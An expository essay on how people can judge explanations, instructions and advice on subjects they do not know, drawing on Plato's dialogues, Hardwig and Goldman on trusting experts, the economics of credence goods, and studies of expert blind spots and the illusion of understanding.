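# Judging explanations, instructions and advice on a subject one does not know

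## The argument that only those who know a subject can judge guidance on it

People mostly seek guidance (any explanation, instruction or advice meant to help someone understand or do something) on subjects they do not know well. Judging whether the guidance is good seems to require the knowledge they lack. Someone who could already tell a sound account of a tax rule from an unsound one would hardly need the account. This is the circularity problem. Plato set it out in several dialogues in the fourth century BC, and since the 1980s philosophers who study knowledge have returned to it, usually by asking when a layperson has good reason to believe an expert.

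For example, a woman with a painful knee might get conflicting advice from two clinicians. A surgeon wants to operate soon because he thinks the torn cartilage will otherwise wear down the joint. A physiotherapist wants her to do exercises for three months and thinks an operation would probably add nothing. Both explain themselves clearly and seem confident. She has to choose between the two plans, but she does not know what torn cartilage does to a knee over ten years. If she reads the research instead, she has to decide which studies are sound, and she is no better able to do that.

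In this situation the patient is a novice, someone who cannot settle questions in the subject from her own knowledge. She may have opinions about it but, as the philosopher Alvin Goldman points out in *Experts* (2001), she does not trust them enough to use them in choosing between advisers. Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can also work out true answers to new questions in it. Where nearly everybody holds many false beliefs, someone who avoids a few of them is still not an expert. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of the word, for someone who knows all the evidence and opinions in a field but is largely wrong about its main questions. Either of the two clinicians could be an expert of that weaker sort. The patient sees only their reputations, and a clinician can have a reputation for expertise without being an expert.

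### Plato's three versions

In Plato's *Protagoras* (in the 1924 volume of *Plato in Twelve Volumes*), a young Athenian called Hippocrates wakes Socrates before dawn. Protagoras has come to town, and Hippocrates wants to pay him for lessons. Protagoras is a sophist, a travelling teacher who charges fees. Hippocrates has never seen him or heard him speak, and relies on everyone's praise of him. When Socrates asks what a sophist teaches, Hippocrates answers that it is clever speaking, but he cannot say on what subject.

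Socrates then compares the sophist to a merchant who sells food for the soul. Food sellers praise everything they sell without knowing what is good for the body, and their customers do not know either, unless they happen to be trainers or doctors. But a buyer can carry food home in a jar and consult someone who knows before eating any of it. A student cannot have a doctrine checked this way, because he takes it into his soul by learning it and leaves already harmed or improved.

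The comparison is weaker than it looks for a good deal of guidance. The woman with the bad knee can write down the surgeon's plan and show it to another clinician before anyone operates, and people can usually understand a claim without believing it. Socrates himself proposes that he and Hippocrates go to hear Protagoras and consult older and wiser people. His worry applies most strongly to long courses of teaching, in which the student's standards change along with his beliefs, so a student at a bad school may come to find its doctrines obvious.

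However, calling in an expert does not help someone who cannot tell who the experts are. Plato's *Charmides*, in the translation of 1927, raises this difficulty. Critias has defined temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge of knowledge itself, and Socrates asks whether anyone who had it could pick out a real doctor. Socrates argues that medicine differs from the other sciences by its subject, health and disease. Anyone who wants to test a doctor as a doctor must therefore check whether what he says about health and disease is true and what he does about them is right, and nobody can check either without knowing medicine. He concludes that only a doctor can tell a doctor from someone who pretends to be one or sincerely thinks he is one, and that in general craftsmen can recognise only others of their own craft. A general knowledge of knowledge could reveal at most that the doctor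 knows something, but not that what he knows is medicine.

Socrates is attacking the idea of an all-purpose skill at spotting experts. The city he and Critias had been imagining depends on this skill, since it runs without error only because its rulers hand every task to whoever understands it. Socrates claims that a test of a doctor has to be a test in medicine, but laypeople can observe plenty about a doctor that is not medical, such as where he trained and whether other doctors send their own families to him. Leaving out this evidence is fair if the question is who can establish that a man knows medicine, but less fair if the question is whether a patient can choose sensibly.

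The problem goes further in the *Meno*, where it remains even after someone has found the right answer. After several failed attempts to define virtue, Meno asks Socrates how one can look for something without knowing anything at all about what it is, and which of the many unknown things one would choose to look for. Even if you do find it, he asks, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?"

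Socrates restates Meno's problem as a dilemma. A man cannot inquire into what he knows, because he has no need to, and he cannot inquire into what he does not know, because he does not know what to inquire about. The restatement drops Meno's last question, which was how someone who found the answer would recognise it. That question is the one that matters for guidance, because an adviser can save a novice the search by giving her the answer, but this does not help her recognise that it is the answer.

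Socrates replies that the soul is immortal, has been born many times and has already learned everything, so what people call learning is really remembering. If he is right, nobody is a complete novice, and people can recognise a true answer because they once knew it. This is a large doctrine to accept to solve one puzzle, but Socrates also gives a practical reason to resist Meno's argument. He says that accepting it makes people idle, while believing they can find things out makes them look.

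### The argument in premises

The three passages rest on much the same reasoning, which fits into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Guidance is good only if it is correct about its subject.
2. Only someone who knows the subject can tell whether guidance on it is correct.
3. The person who needs the guidance does not know the subject.
4. So that person cannot tell whether the guidance is good.

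Even if all of this is true, a novice can still reject some guidance. If guidance has to be correct to be good, a single falsehood makes it bad, and some falsehoods are obvious to anybody. Anyone can see that a manual is bad if it lists five screws to remove from a machine that has four. The woman with the knee problem can tell, without knowing any medicine, that her clinicians cannot both be right about whether an operation would help, although she cannot tell which of them is wrong.

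How much the conclusion matters depends on what "cannot tell" means. If it means only that a novice cannot be certain, the conclusion is true but not very troubling, because the surgeon cannot be certain either, and people often make reasonable decisions without certainty.

A much stronger reading is that novices can do no better than chance, so the patient might as well toss a coin. This would be true only if nothing she can observe were related to which plan is better, including the clinicians' training, how they answer her questions, and what each of them stands to earn. The premises do not come close to establishing this. They concern who can check a medical claim, but a clue can help the patient choose the better plan even if it doesn't let her check what the clinicians say.

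Judging experts better than chance may still be of little use. Suppose that 10 out of 100 people who offer a service are competent, and that 8 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90 have some outward sign of competence, such as a diploma. A customer who picks at random finds a competent person 10 percent of the time. If she picks only among the 26 who have the sign, she succeeds 8 times in 26, or about 31 percent of the time. She does about three times as well as chance but is still wrong more than two times in three, so her case could fit either the claim that novices can judge experts or the claim that they cannot.

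The conclusion can also mean that novices cannot judge guidance before they use it, which is the worry about doctrines and jars. How serious this is depends on the consequences of a mistake. A traveller who follows bad directions to the railway station loses ten minutes and finds out that the directions were bad. Nobody can undo a knee operation, and a patient who feels better afterwards will not know whether she would have recovered without it.

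### Hardwig, Goldman and Wentworth

The philosopher John Hardwig accepted nearly all of the novice's handicaps but concluded that novices should defer to experts anyway. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) starts with a list of things he believes without possessing the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of the carburettor. A layperson has not carried out the inquiry behind such a belief, is not competent to do so, and perhaps never could be. Hardwig cites his own losing struggle with first-year calculus as a reason to doubt that he will ever possess the evidence for relativity. The layperson also cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, who say that a layman who got the use of an observatory and found a result that contradicted astronomy could rightly assume that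 he had made a mistake.

According to Hardwig, a layperson can have good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe a claim, and this is enough to make the layperson's belief in it rational. Being rational then sometimes means refusing to think for oneself, because a person who insisted on judging everything independently would have crude and untested opinions on most subjects.

Hardwig asks how a layperson can know that an adviser is an expert. His answer is close to the one in the *Charmides*. A layperson who asks the right questions might catch a few quacks, but only the more obvious ones, and he would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion that his doctor is incompetent. He can ask other doctors, but then he is relying on them. This does not trouble Hardwig, for two reasons. He defines an expert as someone who has carried out a long and systematic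 inquiry, whether or not the resulting views are true, and he thinks outsiders can usually find out who has done that. He also thinks that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than the layperson's own.

Both reasons depend on the supply of advisers. They work fairly well for cardiologists in a town with a hospital, but not where the adviser may have no expertise at all. Hardwig admits that a person who has no way of finding out who the experts are cannot rationally defer to them. The reasons also help little when two experts disagree. Hardwig mentions the patient with conflicting medical opinions in a footnote, calls the practical problem of finding the best experts "often excruciating", and says only that the patient should not make her own diagnosis.

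Goldman begins roughly from that footnote. He reads Hardwig as holding that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, though he notes that Hardwig, in a 1991 paper, first writes "at least partially blind" and then drops the qualifier. If the trust were blind, the layperson would have no rational justification for it. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a claim may still have her own reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones, or better ones than a rival. Hardwig's own formula allows for such reasons, so their views are closer than the word "blind" suggests, but Goldman adds the comparison between rivals.

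General rules about trust do not tell the patient which of the two to believe. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a person may believe what others say unless there is some reason not to. That rule would let her believe either the surgeon or the physiotherapist, but she cannot believe both. Another expert could compare what each of them says with his own views on knees, but she has no views of her own that she trusts. Goldman therefore asks whether she can justifiably prefer one of them "while remaining" a novice. He rules out going away to study because time, cost or ability will usually prevent it. He thinks that she sometimes can justifiably prefer one, though he calls his paper exploratory and does not claim to have removed every ground for scepticism.

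The same problem arises in hiring. The programmer and essayist Paul Graham wrote that a company cannot get beautiful products just by hiring a great designer, because people without taste will not recognise one. Tilkov (2004), in *Graham on Great Hackers*, quoted the paragraph and said it fascinated him, though he thought the essay was one of Graham's weaker ones. A portfolio is useless to someone who cannot tell whether the work in it is good. Graham thinks awards and past jobs are not much better, since they reflect fashion and schmoozing far more than ability. He concludes that American cars are ugly because people with bad taste run the companies that make them.

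John Wentworth's LessWrong post *What Money Cannot Buy* opens with Graham's paragraph and generalises from it. His best example is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox despite having the wealth of a kingdom. If the king had offered a fortune for protection against the disease, many people would have come to sell him worthless remedies. Someone who had noticed that milkmaids who caught cowpox did not get smallpox later might also have come, but the king could not have told which visitor to take seriously. In a sequel, Wentworth makes a parallel point about power. An American president can order people to do things but cannot order a virus to stop replicating, even though some orders to people would probably have that effect. Wentworth thinks non-experts can use rough filters to remove some of the frauds, but that nothing fully replaces being an expert oneself.

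The king is the more persuasive of the two examples. A car maker with no taste can show drawings to a few thousand buyers, and for its purposes a beautiful car is mostly one that buyers like. Louis XV could in principle have paid someone to count smallpox cases among milkmaids and among other women, but he would first have needed to know that the observation about milkmaids, out of all the things people were telling him, was worth checking.

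### Ways to deny the premises

The premise that the person who needs guidance does not know the subject is only ever roughly true. Meno asked about something one knows nothing at all about, and a note in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meno* connects an emphatic Greek phrase of this kind with the question of whether knowledge is all or nothing. It plainly is not, since the patient knows when her knee hurts and how stairs affect it.

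Most replies dispute the premise that only someone who knows the subject can tell whether guidance is correct. Goldman calls a statement esoteric for a given novice at a given time if she cannot check its truth then, and exoteric if she can. A statement may be esoteric because the novice does not understand the words, or because she understands them but has no way to find out whether it is true. It may also become exoteric later, as a forecast of an eclipse does on the day. The surgeon's statement that the cartilage will wear down the joint is esoteric for the patient, but she can check his statement that the scan is two years old by looking at the date. Goldman expects esoteric statements to make up a large share of any expert's argument, and he adds that the novice is badly placed to judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion. Checking a few statements is therefore not enough for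 the patient to judge the whole case for surgery.

Some answers, though, are hard to find but easy to check. Few people could say offhand which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem NP if a computer can quickly verify a "yes" given the right supporting evidence, and most believe that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly.

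A check can succeed even when the checker entirely lacks the ability being tested. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who sees no difference will guess right half the time. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, and twenty times in a row about one in a million. This comes close to a direct counterexample to the *Charmides*, since someone who cannot see the difference finds out who can. Socrates could reply that the man has learned only that his friend can tell the balls apart, perhaps by a scratch rather than by colour. The test also requires repetition, and the patient cannot test the surgeon's forecast twenty times on the same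 knee.

She can also look for indirect evidence of quality, which concerns the adviser, the text or the results and does not settle the subject's own questions. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime and has no views about who committed it, but he can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have about rival experts, from the arguments they give to their past record. If even one of these has any connection with the truth, novices can do better than chance. The connection may be slight, as Graham's complaint about awards suggests. It can also weaken once advisers learn which signs their clients look for, because pretenders will then display those signs.

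The remaining premise, that guidance is good only if it is correct, has exceptions, although it looks the safest because a wrong dose is bad advice however clearly the doctor explains it. The physiotherapist who calls the knee a hinge is strictly speaking mistaken, since the joint also rotates a little, but the description is good for someone learning to do leg raises. Correctness is also not enough to make guidance good. The exercise plan could be right in every medical detail and still be useless to a woman who cannot work out from the sheet how far to bend her leg, or who works nights and cannot get to the gym. She can judge those points better than the surgeon can.

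## Deciding which qualities of the guidance need judging

The woman with the painful knee can tell that an exercise sheet confuses her, even though she cannot tell whether the exercises would help. If she asks only whether the sheet is good, her ignorance of medicine may stop her from judging even its clarity. The first step in judging guidance is therefore to separate the qualities that make it good, and to work out which matter for the purpose and who can observe them.

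Guidance is correct if its claims about its subject are true, and complete if it leaves out nothing the user needs. A mushroom guide can describe an edible species accurately but omit the poisonous one that looks like it. Guidance fits the user's case if it suits her body, budget, equipment and other circumstances, and it is comprehensible if she understands what the adviser meant. Its effect is what she learns or does because of it. A correct and clear sheet of exercises has no effect if she never looks at it, and an AI system's explanation can give the true reasons for a recommendation and still mislead someone about what to do. An adviser is candid about uncertainty if he expresses as much doubt as the evidence warrants. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain may have been candid even if the day stays dry.

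Which qualities matter depends on how the guidance will be used. Someone who reads about black holes for pleasure loses little if the account leaves something out, but an omission in the instructions for a gas boiler can kill someone. The user can ask what would happen if the guidance lacked each quality. For those that matter, she then needs to know who could notice a fault, and when.

| Quality | Before use | After use | What the user may never observe |
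|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | An expert; the user, for statements she can check | The user, if a mistake has a visible result | A mistake that makes no visible difference to her |
| Completeness | An expert who knows her case | The user, if she can trace some trouble to the gap | An omission whose harm she blames on something else |
| Fit to her case | The user, for her own circumstances; an expert, for technical matters | The user, when the plan proves practical or impractical | Whether another plan would have suited her better |
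| Comprehensibility | Test readers who resemble her; the user, by trying to apply it to an example | The user, if she gets stuck | A misreading that still seems to work |
| Effect on learning or action | Nobody for certain; someone with records of earlier users can estimate it | The user sees what happened | What would have happened without the guidance |
| Candour about uncertainty | The user sees whether the adviser admits doubt; an expert sees whether it is the right amount | Someone who compares many of his forecasts with the results | Whether a single "70 percent" was right |

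### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods in a similar way. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace the scheme to a 1970 paper by Phillip Nelson. Ordinary goods, such as petrol, have characteristics that everybody knows. Buyers have to inspect search goods, such as clothes, before they buy. They discover the quality of experience goods, such as wine, only by buying or consuming them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot fully judge even after using them.

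Good results can mislead, and the usual examples are car repairs and medical treatment. According to *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, new brake shoes work just as well if the old ones had nothing wrong with them, and a patient who has lost a healthy appendix feels no different from one who needed the operation. Bad results can mislead too. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected it.

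The buyer therefore still has reason to worry after paying. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish the fear of paying for work the expert never did from the fear of having received unnecessary treatment. A second mechanic can often tell whether the work was done by looking under the car. It is harder to tell whether the work was needed once the old part has been thrown away, unless the customer is a researcher who knew the car's faults beforehand, as in some economists' field experiments.

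Directions to a railway station and recipes are experience goods. Advice on whether to have a knee operation is a credence good, and so is most advice on diet, since nobody can live the same thirty years on two different diets and compare the results. Pension advice falls between the two because a forecast of what a fund will pay can be checked, but only after the saver has retired.

Most guidance belongs partly to more than one class, so classifying its qualities separately works better. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) suggests classifying the attributes of goods as search or experience, instead of the goods themselves, and Nelson, in *Advertising as Information*, writes of search qualities and experience qualities. A buyer can see the print size in a first-aid manual before paying, and she learns how easy the instructions are to follow when she bandages somebody's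 hand. She may never learn whether the advice on burns was the best available. A nurse could check that advice in the shop, so the class also depends on who is judging.

### When checking is easier than producing

A novice who is told that 8,633 is 89 times 97 can confirm it with one multiplication, whereas finding the factors by trying the prime numbers in order would take 24 divisions. Similarly, someone who doesn't know why her printer has stopped can follow repair instructions and see whether it prints.

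The printer is a good case because she can recognise success, it comes at once, and a printer that has failed all morning is unlikely to start working at that moment by coincidence. A diagnosis is often harder to test because the patient may recover anyway. If a doctor says that a sore throat is bacterial and prescribes an antibiotic, the patient will probably be well in a week. But most sore throats clear up in about a week without treatment, so the patient would probably have recovered even if the diagnosis was wrong.

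Confirming each statement in a piece of guidance does not show whether anything is missing. Suppose the person who gave 89 and 97 as factors of 8,633 adds that no other whole numbers divide it, apart from 1 and 8,633 itself. Multiplying 89 by 97 does not confirm this. The checker also has to make sure that 89 and 97 are prime, which she can do with a few more divisions, because arithmetic has a method for finding every divisor of a number. No such method exists for finding every warning that a boiler manual ought to contain, so a reader could confirm every sentence in the manual and still not know that the warning about carbon monoxide is missing.

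### What experts misjudge about beginners

An expert can supply the missing warning but may misjudge whether a beginner can follow the manual, because knowing a subject does not guarantee knowing what beginners find hard about it.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from school algebra. Researchers asked teachers to rank six problems by how hard pupils would find them. Three were arithmetic and three were algebra, and each kind came as an equation in symbols, an equation in words and a story. For example, 5x + 12 = 47 can become a story about a waiter who works five hours, gets 12 dollars in tips and goes home with 47 dollars. Nathan (2004) reports that 76 percent of 67 teachers expected the symbolic equations to be easiest for algebra students, but these were the hardest, even though the researchers had matched them carefully to the other problems. One explanation is that a pupil can solve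 the waiter's story without algebra, by subtracting the tips and dividing by five, or by guessing an hourly wage and trying it out.

In *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, Nathan and Petrosino (2003) gave the ranking task to 48 trainee secondary teachers to examine whether mathematical education made a difference. Those who had studied more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that pupils must master equations before they can solve word problems, and this held whether or not the trainees planned to teach mathematics.

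In *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge*, Lo (2006) repeated the study with 40 trainees at a university in the American Midwest and added a ten-question algebra test. The trainees who did better on the test were again more likely to put symbols first. In an earlier survey of 105 working teachers that Lo describes, high school teachers made the least accurate predictions and middle school teachers the most accurate. But one trainee Lo interviewed scored high in algebra and still expected pupils to manage words before symbols, so people can know the subject well without making the mistake.

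These samples are small, and the mathematics itself may not be the cause. Koedinger and Nathan (2004) cite an analysis in which nine of ten textbooks introduced new topics with symbols and brought in story problems later. Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers’ and Researchers’ Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, found that the predictions closely matched the view implicit in textbooks. People who have studied more mathematics have usually spent more years with such books and may have absorbed their order. Whatever the cause, most of these teachers would have suggested the hardest starting point to a beginner who asked for the easiest.

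Expertise also affects how people write instructions. Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001), in *Bothered by abstraction*, had experts and beginners tell novices how to wire an electronic circuit. The experts used more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. An instruction like "Connect the switch in series" is little use to someone who does not know what "in series" means, though it is shorter than a list of which wire goes into which hole and may help a learner more with her next circuit.

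Experts can misjudge time as well. OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, describes an experiment in which Pamela Hinds and her team studied predictions of how long beginners would take to learn simple mobile phone tasks, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. The more expert the predictors were, the more they underestimated the time. This is a vendor's summary, so it deserves less weight than the algebra studies, but the problem is familiar from recipes that take beginners longer than the stated twenty minutes.

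A user also can't safely rely on an expert's confidence that he explains things well. *The Curse of Expertise* reports that expertise made people more confident that they could explain many different phenomena, and that they were surprised by the limits of their understanding when they tried. People with more education judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar, but not on topics related to their college major. An expert who wants to know whether beginners can use his instructions would do better to give them to a few beginners and watch where they go wrong.

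### Aims that a learner cannot yet value

In these examples the novice at least knows what she wants, such as a working printer or a knee that does not hurt. The circularity problem is more serious when a learner does not yet know what she could want.

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes an adult who offers a clever seven-year-old sweets for playing chess, and more sweets for winning. The sweets are external to chess, because the child could get them in other ways. Chess also has internal goods, such as its particular kind of analytical skill, which people can get only by playing chess or something very like it. As long as the child plays only for sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes the child will later find reasons in the game itself to play. He thinks people without experience of a practice are not competent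 to judge its internal goods. He also thinks a beginner has to accept the authority of the best standards reached so far, though they remain open to criticism.

If MacIntyre is right, the child cannot tell whether a chess teacher is leading him towards anything worth having. Showing him the results would not help much, because he would not see what was good about them. This goes further than Socrates' argument about doctors, since a patient who cannot recognise medical knowledge still wants to be healthy.

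In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard explains how it can still be rational to start. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to value classical music more than she does now. Callard calls the student's reason proleptic, meaning that it rests on a value she grasps only in part and expects to grasp better later. The student may have to bribe herself to sit through a symphony, as the adult bribes the child, but she hopes to stop needing bribes eventually.

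Callard gives the student a reason to take a class but not a way to choose between two teachers. Like the student, a recruit to a sect may believe that he sees only a little of the value of its teaching and will see the rest in time. After some years he may well think that he sees it, as Socrates feared when he warned Hippocrates about taking doctrines into the soul. The recruit could look for people who spent years in the sect and then left. They have the experience that MacIntyre requires and less reason to defend what they were taught. The sect can answer that they left because they never really understood, and an outsider cannot easily refute this.

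The difficulty mostly concerns one row of the table, the effect on the learner. The child can still look up whether bishops move diagonally, and he can test whether he has understood an explanation of checkmate by trying to deliver checkmate. His parents can ask how the teacher's former pupils do in tournaments, although winning is only a rough sign of what MacIntyre has in mind. Much everyday guidance, such as help with a tax return, does not raise the problem because few people seek it in order to develop a love of the subject.

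### A medicine leaflet

Suppose a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure buys ibuprofen for back pain. The adult dose in the leaflet is one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day, at least four hours apart, with no more than six tablets in 24 hours. He wants to relieve the pain without harming himself, so a wrong dose or a missing warning matters far more to him than a poor account of how ibuprofen works.

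He can test at home whether the leaflet is comprehensible. If he takes two tablets at eight in the morning, he should be able to work out that he may take two more at noon, and that a third dose of two would bring him to the limit. If he and his wife come up with different times, at least one of them has misread it.

To judge fit, he checks whether the leaflet's warnings cover his situation. If he reads that people on blood pressure tablets should speak to a pharmacist first, he knows what to do without knowing why. If he finds nothing about the tablets, he cannot tell whether the writers considered the combination harmless or forgot about it. A pharmacist would notice the omission, knowing that ibuprofen can make some blood pressure medicines less effective.

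He cannot check whether six tablets is the correct limit. Taking seven would be risky and would not tell him, because a limit of this kind is meant to prevent harm that affects only some people, sometimes after weeks. The leaflet may also list a side effect as affecting up to 1 in 100 users. He can see that the risk is disclosed and given a number, but only someone with records of many users can check whether the number is right.

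If his back stops hurting after five days, he will not have learned much about the leaflet, since back pain often eases in that time without treatment. He would learn more by showing the pharmacist his box of blood pressure tablets and asking about the dose and the missing warnings before he takes the first tablet for his back.

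## Relying on how well people think they understood

The man with the ibuprofen leaflet could check whether he had understood it by working out when to take his tablets. Few readers do this, and most just notice whether a text made sense to them. This feeling comes immediately, without effort or expert help, and for many explanations it is the only evidence a novice has. Websites and universities also collect it from many people through likes, star ratings and course questionnaires.

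Someone who gets lost halfway through a set of instructions usually knows it, and she is the best judge of whether she is confused. Her feeling of having understood is less reliable, because she may have missed a step without noticing or followed every step of a false explanation.

Education researchers use the term "illusion of understanding" for a learner's mistaken belief that she has understood something after an explanation. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022) divides it into four beliefs: that the explanation is correct, that it is easy to follow, that the learner has understood the topic, and that she needs no further teaching on it. A questionnaire can measure how strongly people hold these beliefs, but finding out whether the beliefs are mistaken requires checking the explanation against the facts and testing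 what people know.

### A false explanation that feels as clear as a true one

A cyclist who stops pedalling soon comes to a halt. Many people conclude from this that a force has to keep acting on an object to keep it moving, or that a moving object holds a store of force that runs out. In Newton's physics, a force changes an object's motion. The bicycle slows down because friction acts on it. If no force acted on it, it would keep rolling at the same speed.

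Kulgemeyer and Wittwer made a video of each account. Both lasted a little over two minutes and used the same narrator, stick figures and golf ball example. In the correct video, friction stops the ball, while in the misleading one the ball stops because it has used up its stored force. The researchers randomly assigned 149 first-year students training as primary school teachers at a German university to watch one of the videos. Most of the students had taken no physics in their last three years of school.

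The students answered nine questions before and after watching. Each question had two answers that were right according to Newton and two that would be right if the misconception were true, so the researchers could score both kinds of belief. They also asked how strongly the students agreed with statements such as "I understand what force means in physics."

| | Misleading video | Correct video |
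|---|---|---|
| Score for correct physics, before and after | 48%, then 50% | 45%, then 63% |
| Score for the misconception, before and after | 34%, then 65% | 33%, then 35% |
| Belief of having understood (1 is strongest, 5 is weakest) | 1.66 | 1.71 |

Students who watched the misleading video were about as convinced that they had understood as those who watched the correct one, and the small difference between the groups could easily be chance. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the misleading video to produce the stronger belief, because it agrees with everyday experience. A novice who felt sure that she had understood would therefore have had no reason to think she had seen the correct video.

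The test questions closely followed the videos, so some students may only have repeated what they had just heard. They may also have trusted a video more because researchers at their own university showed it to them. But similar videos are popular even without researchers showing them. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer describe one on a German YouTube channel that explains force by saying that a car has a lot of it. By June 2021 it had nearly 600,000 views, 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes, and one commenter thought it was much better than what their teacher did.

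A correct explanation can also leave a misconception in place. THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* (2015) describes experiments by Derek Muller, who makes science videos. Students who already had wrong theories about flying basketballs watched a plain, correct explanation. Some thought they knew the material and did not need to pay much attention, and they came away more confident in their wrong theories. Muller then made a version in which actors playing a student and a teacher discussed the mistakes. *Saying the Wrong Thing* (2008), a paper by Muller and his colleagues, reports that students learned more from versions that discussed misconceptions than from a plain lecture. Muller has said that students described the plain version as clear and the dialogue as confusing, so students asked to choose the clearer video might well have picked the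 worse one.

### Confident lecturers and difficult classes

The way someone delivers an explanation can change how much people think they learned from it. In 2013 the psychologist Shana Carpenter and three colleagues showed students a short video about why calico cats are nearly always female. In one version the instructor stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other she hunched over her notes and read the same script haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version thought they had learned more but did not remember significantly more. They also rated the fluent instructor as better prepared and more effective.

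This kind of illusion does most harm if it makes people stop studying too soon. In a second experiment, Carpenter and her colleagues let students study the script after watching the video. Those who had seen the fluent instructor did not spend significantly less time on it than the others. The students may have overestimated how much they knew without studying less as a result.

A one-minute clip is also much shorter than a typical lecture. In *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016) used a 22-minute lecture, again with the same instructor speaking either confidently or hesitantly. Students rated the confident version higher but did not reliably score better on the test. They were also no more confident overall, which suggests that a longer lecture gives people other ways to judge their learning. Later findings are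 closer to the original result. In *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found the effect the title describes. Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found that fluency in online lectures could bias students' ratings of the instructor and their sense of how much they had learned, without affecting what they learned.

These experiments isolate delivery by keeping the words the same, but real lecturers differ in other ways too. *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* found the link in an actual course, but a lecturer may speak fluently because she knows the subject well and has prepared, in which case her students are right to rate her highly. A hesitant lecturer may also do more damage over a term than in an experiment, because bored students can stop coming. *Does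 Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, on the blog Improve with Metacognition, is sceptical of more artificial experiments on how easily people can take in material, and doubts that the effects they find make real studying worse. It recommends research on realistic differences, such as those between lecturers.

One such difference is whether students listen or work. Deslauriers and his colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or to active classes, where students spend much of the time working on problems themselves. Both groups had the same content and handouts. The students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less, although their opinion was still positive.

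Felt understanding was a worse guide in the physics classes than in Carpenter's experiments. Carpenter found that people learned about as much from either version, so a student would have lost little or nothing by choosing the fluent instructor. In the physics study, a student who chose the class where she felt she had learned more would have chosen the one that taught her less. The likely reason is that people who struggle with a problem notice what they cannot do, and beginners may take the struggle as a sign of poor teaching. In a smooth lecture the instructor does the difficult steps, so students have fewer chances to find out that they could not do them themselves.

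### What people find when they use an explanation

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

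The illusion was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for procedures and the plots of films. Someone who wonders whether she knows the capital of Peru either recalls Lima or doesn't. But when she thinks about a lock, she can picture the key turning and the bolt sliding back, and may not notice that she doesn't know what happens in between. If this is right, people can trust their feeling that they have understood the way to the station more than their feeling that they have understood why an exercise helps their knee.

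A teacher could therefore try to correct the illusion by having people use an explanation. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, tried this in two experiments with trainee primary teachers. In the first, 244 students took part in at least one session and 184 attended the main one. They all watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy, which explained, among other things, that energy changes form and that its total stays the same. About half of them then had 30 minutes to apply these ideas to a car driving uphill and a lamp powered by a wind turbine.

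The half-hour task made students less confident that they had understood, but it did not improve what they knew. On a scale where 5 is the strongest belief of having understood, their average rating fell from 3.60 to 3.30, while students who only watched the video averaged 3.59. On a test of the energy concept, those who did the task scored 49 percent and the others scored 50 percent.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if it is more accurate. Since the scores were poor, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer consider the lower ratings more realistic. They also report that confidence was more closely related to knowledge after the task, with a correlation of 0.36 against 0.21 in the group that only watched. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) With only about 90 students in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Some statements in the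 questionnaire had also been reworded to refer to the task instead of the video, which may account for part of the drop in confidence.

The second experiment, with 175 participants, helps with the last problem. One group applied the ideas to new cases, as before, while another only repeated the video's main points and its own examples. Both answered the same reworded questionnaire. Confidence fell from 3.57 to 3.21 among those who applied the ideas and from 3.70 to 3.53 among those who repeated them. Trying an explanation on a new case therefore seems to reduce unjustified confidence more than reciting it.

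It is less clear whether the effect lasts. Only 48 students from the three groups came back about a month later, and those who had only watched the video were by then the least confident. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer still argue for a lasting benefit, because confidence was related to knowledge only among the students who had done a task. However, the students who only watched had known less about energy before the experiment, although Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer write the opposite in their discussion. The comparison is too weak to support much of a conclusion.

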